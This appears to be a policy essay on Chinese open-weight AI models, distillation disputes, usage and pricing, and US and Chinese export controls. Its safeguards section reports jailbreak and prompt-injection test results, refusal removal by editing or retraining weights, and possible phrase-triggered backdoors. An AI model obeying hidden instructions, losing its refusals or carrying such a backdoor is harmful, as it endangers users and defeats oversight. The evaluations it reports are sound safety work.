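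OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had used its models in violation of its terms of service. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had disguised their access by going through other companies' services. Later that month Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

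DeepSeek had answered the OpenAI charge in 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. It said that it had trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately included another model's output. It conceded that some of those pages contained text from OpenAI's models, so the base model could have picked up some of those models' knowledge. None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation.

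If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges had 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion tokens, about 0.04% of a 40-trillion-token pretraining set, so Claude can't have been the source of most of what Kimi knows. But the R1 experiment shows that under a million good examples can change how well a model reasons, and Moonshot had several times that many exchanges. DeepSeek had far fewer, 150,000, which is less than a fifth of the number of examples it took from its own R1 for the Qwen experiment. These counts leave out any accounts Anthropic didn't catch and any use of other companies' models.

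Kimi K3's hacking results may be another sign of distillation. In July, British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run an attacker's code on the target, the worst outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this gap. American companies block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would have had few good examples of hacking to learn from.

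That was plausible in July, but K3.1 Pro makes it harder to treat distillation as the main explanation. Moonshot says the improvement came from reinforcement learning on the same base model, and that the company removed cybersecurity data before release. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, and Anthropic lets only selected partners use Mythos. General programming skill learned from Claude could have helped, but nobody outside Moonshot can say how much. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a joint report that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The published counts support a weaker claim, that distillation has shortened the last stage of training by some months for some companies.

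If so, better defenses against distillation would widen the gap but not make it permanent. A model that depends on distilling another model also has trouble surpassing it. This fits the record so far, as Chinese models have followed closely but have not led.

### Who uses the models

Nobody knows how widely these models are used worldwide, because downloaded copies don't send usage data to anyone. Each available count covers only one channel. A study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American models at 16%. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one copy can serve a million people or never be opened, and automated systems download the same file repeatedly.

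OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers use hundreds of models through one account, counts actual traffic. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of its tokens over the year to November 2025 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. In one week of February 2026, Chinese models on its rankings processed 4.1 trillion tokens and American ones 2.9 trillion. But OpenRouter's customers compare prices and switch models easily, while large companies mostly buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, so Chinese models have a smaller share of the whole market than of OpenRouter's traffic.

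American hosts of open models have also grown quickly. Fireworks, one of the largest, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that this is twice what OpenAI's service for programmers handled in late March, though the two figures are months apart and Fireworks also serves American open models.

Besides Cursor, whose Composer 2.5 is a retrained Kimi, the House report's examples of American companies using Chinese models include Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Airbnb's chief executive had said a year earlier that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that much of this use is hard to track. The Cursor case supports this, since its users found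 out that they were using a Chinese model only because outsiders noticed and the company confirmed it.

Chinese open-weight developers have so far earned little revenue from the use of their models. CAISI reports that Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. When a developer releases its weights, Fireworks and other companies can sell access to the same model, so the developer earns money only from customers who prefer to buy from it directly, or from closed versions and related services.

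### What the same work costs

People usually choose Chinese models for their price. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says they are up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American models on OpenRouter. The difference is now much smaller at the top of the market. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

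Take a programming agent that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million in the course of a job.

| Model | Reading 10 million tokens | Writing 1 million tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (launch price) | $17.40 | $3.48 | about $21 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $40 | $20 | $60 |

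These are list prices, without discounts for text that a model has already read. Comparing them also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. A cheap model that needs three attempts can cost more than an expensive one that succeeds on the first. According to Doolpa, CAISI compared the cost of running whole benchmarks and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than an American reference model.

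A company can also run the models itself, paying for hardware instead of tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro is poorly suited to a small office because its weights fill about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which takes ten of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold the weights. Small Qwen models cost almost nothing to run and may be good enough for sorting customer messages.

### Safeguards, security flaws and censorship

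Older DeepSeek models did poorly on security tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working on, such as an email telling an assistant to send out its user's passwords.

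GLM-5.2 is better protected. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind hijacked it, and it refused most openly malicious hacking questions. But when the testers asked it to build an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

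Refusals are a weak protection in open-weight models because a user can identify the internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edit it out of the weights, or retrain the model on examples of compliance. Leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model is a more durable safeguard. Moonshot tried this with hacking, but its model's score on the company's own attack benchmark fell only from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*. Finding flaws in software is so close to ordinary programming that a developer probably can't remove the first skill and keep the second.

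Chinese models censor political topics, but this is easier to fix. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. In early 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics and published a version that answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Most companies that use a Chinese model to write code will never ask it about Tiananmen, but politics can also affect the code. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote programs with serious flaws 19% of the time on neutral requests and 27% when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

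Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, and ordinary tests would miss that unless they happened to include the phrase. None of these evaluations found such a backdoor in a Chinese model. Running the weights on American servers stops the developer from collecting users' data, a real danger with DeepSeek's own app, but it does not remove a flaw trained into the weights.

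## American measures against Chinese open-weight models

American officials worry that companies and agencies will come to depend on Chinese open-weight models, and that hackers will use them. The US government can limit who uses a model inside the United States and make future models harder to train, but it can't take back weights that have already been published.

### Government devices and contracts

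The first restrictions came within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. The Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices. These bans mainly target DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China, and administrators can enforce them by blocking the app on equipment they manage. The bans do little to restrict use of the weights, because a vendor can run the same model on American servers inside a product with another name.

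In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. Congress enacted part of this proposal for the military that December in the annual defense authorization act, which required the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from its systems and barred contractors from using it on defense contracts.

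A broader rule would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. In July 2025 the American company Nvidia released the OpenReasoning-Nemotron models, which it made by retraining one Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on answers from another, DeepSeek's R1. If the rule covered models like these, it would remove some of the American alternatives that Congress wants agencies to buy. If it didn't, a contractor could avoid the rule by slightly retraining a Chinese model.

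### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published the fullest official case for restrictions. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they began their investigation in April to find out whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

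Airbnb said that a customized Qwen model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that both companies said they had never paid a Chinese developer. Sales figures would therefore not reveal this use. Airbnb also said that the great majority of its AI runs on American models, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News.

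The chairmen compare this to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment in American phone networks, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. DoorDash's answers don't fit the comparison well. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Models can also be harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, as Cursor's maker, Anysphere, did with Kimi.

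The evidence on security is uneven. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker who breached several South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Both are good reasons to fear what criminals will do with the weights, but neither shows that Airbnb's copy of Qwen endangers Airbnb. The chairmen also cite Chinese military tenders that require DeepSeek and other models, but these are even weaker evidence about the safety of an American company's own copy, since any army can download a public model.

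The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen would keep Chinese models out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, and out of federal systems and contracts unless an agency obtained a waiver. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically, and they propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product and where they came from. The list is probably the most useful of these proposals, because a power company can't avoid a Chinese model that it doesn't know it has bought. It would depend on suppliers being honest and knowing what their own suppliers used.

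The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder measure, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Officials hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, though it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Diplomacy is probably a factor, since the chairmen published their report hours after Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi in Shenzhen.

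### Whether a general ban could be enforced

The most likely legal basis for a wider ban is the Commerce Department's power under IEEPA to prohibit dealings in information technology from foreign adversaries. The department used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. That order also stopped updates, which antivirus software needs to stay useful, but it did not penalize people who kept using their copies. A downloaded model, by contrast, needs no updates from its developer. A ban on Qwen would also face challenges under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials and, if courts treat weights as speech, under the First Amendment.

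Congress could pass a stricter law. A bill Senator Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned importing AI technology developed in China, and critics warned that it could make downloading DeepSeek a crime. It has not become law.

Such a ban would work quite well against large companies. A few American firms host most of the Chinese models that businesses use over the internet, and these firms would remove the models rather than risk prosecution. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash have lawyers, auditors and employees who might report a violation. An inspector with access to a company's model could often tell that it was based on a Chinese one, because retraining usually changes the weights only slightly. A company could evade this check by training a new model on the Chinese model's answers, but it would need a strong motive to take that much trouble.

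A ban would be harder to enforce against private users. The authorities could order Hugging Face to remove the model files, but people would then get them from foreign sites or from each other. Finding a copy on a personal computer would require searching it. A rule about which model to use would hardly deter a criminal who already plans to hack a bank, and the ban would not reach criminals in other countries. So a general ban could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models but would do very little to prevent hacking.

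### Chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing

Export controls affect future models. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and it has changed the limits several times. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. By Commerce's measure, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

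A January 2026 rule set the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Commerce Department reviews each application separately, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and a seller can't ship more than half as many to China as it ships to American customers. The US government also collects 25% of the chips' value. Beijing at first discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

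Controls on chipmaking tools affect how many chips China can make for itself. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and China has never received one. Since 2023, Japan and the Netherlands have joined the United States in restricting some older tools. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China linked these restrictions to weaker Chinese chips, dependence on foreign cloud computing and lagging models, but found gaps in the rules and their enforcement.

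Smuggling is one gap in American export controls on chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

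Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce's export rules don't cover cloud computing, so Chinese developers can generally rent chips abroad legally. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers. Commerce has warned cloud providers that they may need a license if they know a customer is training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but the warning doesn't cover ordinary commercial training. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce control such rentals.

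A single run needs surprisingly few chips. On the earlier assumption of 40 trillion training tokens, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so at 40% of peak speed 10,000 of them would need

2.5 × 10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^6 seconds

or 72 days. That is about 7% of the smuggled chips in the median estimate for 2024. Controls would have to be nearly airtight to prevent a run of this size.

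Chip export controls have a clearer effect on a developer's other work than on its training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. But a House panel reported that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of now-restricted chips, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. If so, most of them were available for experiments and for serving customers. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had returned to Nvidia's for training. Moonshot said this summer that demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its chips to the limit.

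That shortage may even encourage companies to publish weights, because a developer that can't serve many customers itself can still win users if Fireworks or Amazon runs its model on American chips. If so, the controls would slow Chinese training but lead to more open releases.

Most analysts expect export controls to delay China rather than give the United States a permanent lead. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) places more emphasis on evasion, citing a gray market that is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. But the United States still has much more total computing power than China, and a delay of some months could be valuable if Americans used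 it to make their own systems safer.

### What the Entity List can do

The Entity List names foreign companies to which Americans may not send controlled goods, software or technology without a license. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the list in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report. A listing would restrict what Americans send to the laboratories, not the models Americans download from them, so the article's claim that it would effectively block American access to their technology is mistaken.

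The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. A listing makes it harder to buy American chips and proprietary software, and it may deter banks, investors and customers. The added harm is probably modest for a laboratory that already can't legally buy the best chips.

Export law is also limited because it generally doesn't cover published technology. The Biden administration's abandoned rule on model weights covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted any published model, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains.

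*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, "but only at the right chokepoints". Computing power is the obvious candidate. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about ten H200s just to hold its weights, and a group that wanted thousands of copies attacking networks at once would need a data center. Controls on chips and rented computing could limit an operation of that size. They could not stop someone with one server, who can still do real damage because attacks in AISI's tests cost only about $42 per success.

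The US government could also act just before an American open-weight model is released, by requiring a license to publish it, but it has no such power over the Chinese developer Moonshot.

### Defenses against distillation

American companies can make their closed models harder to copy. Since 2024 OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning and shown a summary instead, which gives a model trained on the output less to learn from. It also asks some business customers to verify their identity before using its most advanced models. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused service to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. It uses classifiers to look for patterns typical of distillation, such as many accounts sending similar requests. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation campaigns through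 an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

Copying is hard to detect because a careful copier uses many accounts that each look like an ordinary customer's. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Companies therefore have to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or synchronized traffic. Stricter identity checks help, but they also burden honest customers, and resellers can pass them and then sell their access.

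The government mostly helps by sharing information. In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale campaigns, likely with Beijing's awareness. Some members of Congress also want penalties. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, described in PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*, would punish foreign firms that extract abilities from American models. Penalties would matter most to companies that want American customers or investors.

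Distillation is only one way to get good training data. Chinese laboratories also buy about $500 million of it a year from American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes report that the House chairmen cite. Congress could restrict those sales far more easily than police millions of chatbot conversations. Neither step would remove abilities from models that are already public.

### American open-weight models

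There would be less need for rules against Qwen and Kimi if American companies could download something equally cheap and capable. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active, and runs on a single data-center chip. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family, Meta has released Muse Glimmer, and the start-up Thinking Machines has released Inkling, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

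None of these has caught up with the leading Chinese models. The best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest ranking that the House committees reviewed. By Raschka's measure in early December, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reason is at least partly commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to closed models, and publishing their best weights would let any cloud company undercut them. Nvidia has the opposite incentive because free models increase demand for its chips, so it may be the most dependable American supplier of open models.

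Federal support for open models has been small. Trump's AI Action Plan endorsed them in July 2025, and a month later the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, to build open models for science. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every day and a half last quarter. Garbarino and Moolenaar want the government to give open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to buy their products. Purchases might achieve more than a one-time grant because they would give developers steady revenue.

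American open models would reduce dependence on China but not the danger from hackers, who could download them just as easily. A strong enough American release would increase that danger. Hedlin (2026) therefore argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the national priority should be *safer* open-weight models. Some evidence suggests this is possible for biology. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed texts on dangerous biology from a small model's training data, and the model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the subject. Moonshot's limited success suggests that the method works less well for hacking.

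A crash program to match Kimi would also conflict with Amodei's proposal to slow the frontier if the program paid for new large training runs. It would conflict less if American companies published the weights of models they had already trained, some months after the closed versions came out.

### The case against restrictions

When officials hinted in the summer of 2026 that they might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, much of the industry campaigned against it. Start-ups have the most to lose. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that 20–30% of the start-ups pitching to the firm used open models, and that about 80% of those used Chinese ones. Together, these figures imply that about 16–24% of the start-ups used Chinese models. A ban would make many of them pay more for a closed model or rebuild their product on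 a weaker American one. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) makes the same argument about costs, which isn't wrong just because Global Times is Chinese state media and Beijing has an interest in it.

Researchers rely on open weights for work that closed models don't allow. They can inspect and modify Qwen and repeat one another's experiments on it, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time. Government testers also need Chinese models, so any ban would have to exempt research.

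Some opponents also reject the economic argument for protection. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that if customers keep paying for frontier abilities, free models pose little threat to the frontier companies, and if customers switch, the premium wasn't worth paying. This is a good answer to complaints about low prices, but it is weaker where a developer cut its costs by copying a competitor through fraudulent accounts, because companies may invest less in research that others can take cheaply.

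American rules on Chinese open-weight models would not bind foreign users. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic and promoted it as free of borders, and a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, according to Lawfare. If only American companies stopped using Chinese models, their competitors in Brazil or Japan would still save money by using them.

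Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. For Chinese models, American regulators would have to apply most of those duties to the companies that host or build on them. A hospital or grid operator could reasonably face much stricter rules than a start-up that uses Qwen to sort customer messages.

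## China's controls on its own models

Unlike the American government, the Chinese government could stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing their next models. So far it has let the releases continue, but in October 2026 it proposed requiring an export license for the largest and most capable models, including open-weight ones. Developers already have to register such releases in advance. The government could also restrict training inside China, though there is no public sign that it has done so for safety reasons.

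### From the summer talks to the October draft

In June and early July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites three people familiar with the talks. The limits could apply to closed and open models, though perhaps only to future ones. Officials also discussed restricting who may fund AI start-ups and making it a national security offense to leak or steal AI technology.

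Later that month, regulators were also considering controls on chip technology and important training data to keep the West from obtaining them, according to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026). Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) adds model weights and chip designs to the list.

Two of Reuters' sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to attack Chinese software. Withholding Chinese models would not protect anyone from Mythos, but Mythos did show officials what others might soon be able to do with Chinese models.

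On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. In 2020 Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok. The previous revision, in July 2025, added battery technology, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

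The new draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The table lists the main AI items. It draws on Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the draft's annex; Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026); and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

| Technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
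| Models trained on China's "core data" | export ban |
| Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work | export ban |
| AI that generates malicious code | export ban |
| Models with at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on public evaluations | license |
| Models trained on "important data", whatever their size | license |
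| AI that discovers software vulnerabilities | license |
| AI chip designs at 14 nanometers or below | license |
| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | license |

Chinese law defines core data as data that bears on national security, the "lifelines" of the economy or major public interests. Important data is the category one level below.

A large model needs a license if it meets any of the three tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.78 trillion parameters, so it meets the second, although by the earlier estimate its base model took only a quarter of 10^26 FLOP to pretrain. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and probably took even less compute, so it would need a license only if it ranked in the top ten or met one of the other items. Unlike a compute threshold, the ranking test can't go out of date. But a developer can't know before training whether its model will rank that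 high, and the ranking may depend on which evaluations officials choose. Since the ranking that counts is the one at the time of export, a company with a smaller model could also wait to publish until newer models had pushed it out of the top ten.

Under the draft, foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), because the weights would stay with the developer. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as the difference between offering a service and transferring the technology behind it. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, so it would not apply to already published weights. New open releases are not exempt, but the Commerce Ministry says they could qualify for automatic licensing, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine,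 and Solar Techs*.

Officials could later make that licensing less automatic. Under regulations dating from 2001, the ministry has 30 working days to review an ordinary application to export restricted technology and 15 more to approve the resulting contract. Moving open releases to this procedure would delay foreign access by about two months without requiring the ministry to announce a ban.

The comment period ended on November 15, and the ministries had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December, but the registration requirement has applied since October 16. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. MiniMax also told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for some of its models. Token Runner points out that registration is not a license, but the CCTV-linked account's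 wording sounds much like permission. Stan quotes it as writing that the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights".

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, while the duty was in force, even though the model is well over the parameter limit. The release fits Catherine Thorbecke's view in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now.

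### Xi's Shanghai speech

On July 17, ten days after Reuters reported the talks, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers abroad concluded from this that China was fully committed to open weights.

Webster disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Openness was the first of Xi's four points about AI, but the second was to "ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models, where it had a broader meaning. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The October draft supports this reading, since it lets officials decide about each model separately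 and put off a general decision.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown. Anyone who wants to reach many people online in China has to pass identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks hacking is a more plausible reason for officials to act. In August he thought that point had not yet come, citing Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American hacking tests.

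That evidence is out of date, because K3.1 Pro has since roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Chinese officials who feared what Americans could do with Mythos have good reason to fear a comparable model that any criminal can download and use to attack a Chinese bank.

### Which Chinese powers affect training

China has no publicly known law that caps the size of a training run or requires permission to start one. Its generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules don't cover research that stays inside a company, so a developer could train a very large model for internal use without registering it. They do require developers of public services to obtain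 training data lawfully. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

China's export law could interfere with training abroad, though it does not restrict training inside the country. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centers, and training there may require a company to send weights or source code out of China. According to Yicai Global, data centers abroad that a Chinese company built and runs itself could qualify for automatic licensing. The examples given do not include rented data centers, so a developer that rents chips in Malaysia might need an ordinary license to move a restricted model there. The rules on data could also affect training inside China, because a developer that hopes to publish its model would have to train it without core data.

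The national security offense that officials discussed in the summer would fall under the 2015 National Security Law, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. It would deter employees from taking secrets to a competitor but would not prevent a release that the developer had approved. Article 59 of the law could matter more for training, because it provides for security reviews of key technologies, construction projects and other major activities that might endanger national security. Officials could probably use it as a legal basis for halting a dangerous training run, though no public case of this is known.

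The government also controls who can buy an AI company and where its technology goes. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China that had reorganized as a Singapore company. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes the decision, without naming the companies, as the first prohibition that China has disclosed under its security review of foreign investment. Since July 1, new rules have also extended export law to technology that leaves China as part of an investment abroad, according to *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, by the law firm Zhong Lun. A start-up would therefore have trouble escaping Beijing's rules by moving to Singapore.

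The Chinese government could restrict training most directly through chips and data centers. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying and testing certain Nvidia chips. Regulators later blocked ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers. The regulators wanted to promote Chinese chips, but a similar order could deprive a developer of the computing power for a large training run. The state also owns the main electricity grids.

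Chinese officials can act quickly against a company. In November 2020 they stopped the initial public offering of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to begin. It was expected to be the largest ever. An American developer could ask a court to block an order to halt a training run, but a Chinese company would have little hope of getting a court to do so. China could therefore probably stop a large domestic run faster than the United States. It has shown little interest in doing this, and its interventions over the past two years have mostly aimed to keep technology in China or reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

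### Reasons to publish and reasons to stop

Open releases have helped both the companies and the state. Webster thinks DeepSeek's success showed other start-ups how a release can attract investors and talent, and that foreigners who use Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. Publishing also helps companies that have too few chips to serve many customers. Once foreign programmers have built their tools around Qwen, they are more likely to choose the next version, which gives Chinese companies some influence over technical standards. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which may appeal to officials who resent the chip controls.

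The need for revenue may end some open releases before government controls do. Z.ai and MiniMax have public shareholders. Stan mentions reports that DeepSeek raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October, and those investors will presumably want a return. Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed. The draft catalogue would push companies slightly further toward closed models, because they would need a license to publish a restricted model's weights but not to sell access to it.

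Fear of theft is a better reason to guard unreleased models and training methods than to stop publishing models, because nobody needs to steal a model that is free to download. Chinese officials might also object to American companies building products on Chinese models, as Cursor did with Kimi. But this is one way Chinese technology gains users abroad, so if China prevented it, it would lose some of the influence that open releases bring.

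Keeping weights inside China would also be difficult. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system, later summarized in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. It would require only a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from publishing them or required to restrict them to domestic use. But if a company published weights for everyone in China, a single user could upload them to a foreign site. The government could limit access to approved companies, but most Chinese universities and small businesses would also lose access.

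A partial closure therefore seems more likely than a complete one. Most Chinese models would stay open, while the strongest would come out later or only as a paid service.

### What closure would mean for the argument in the West

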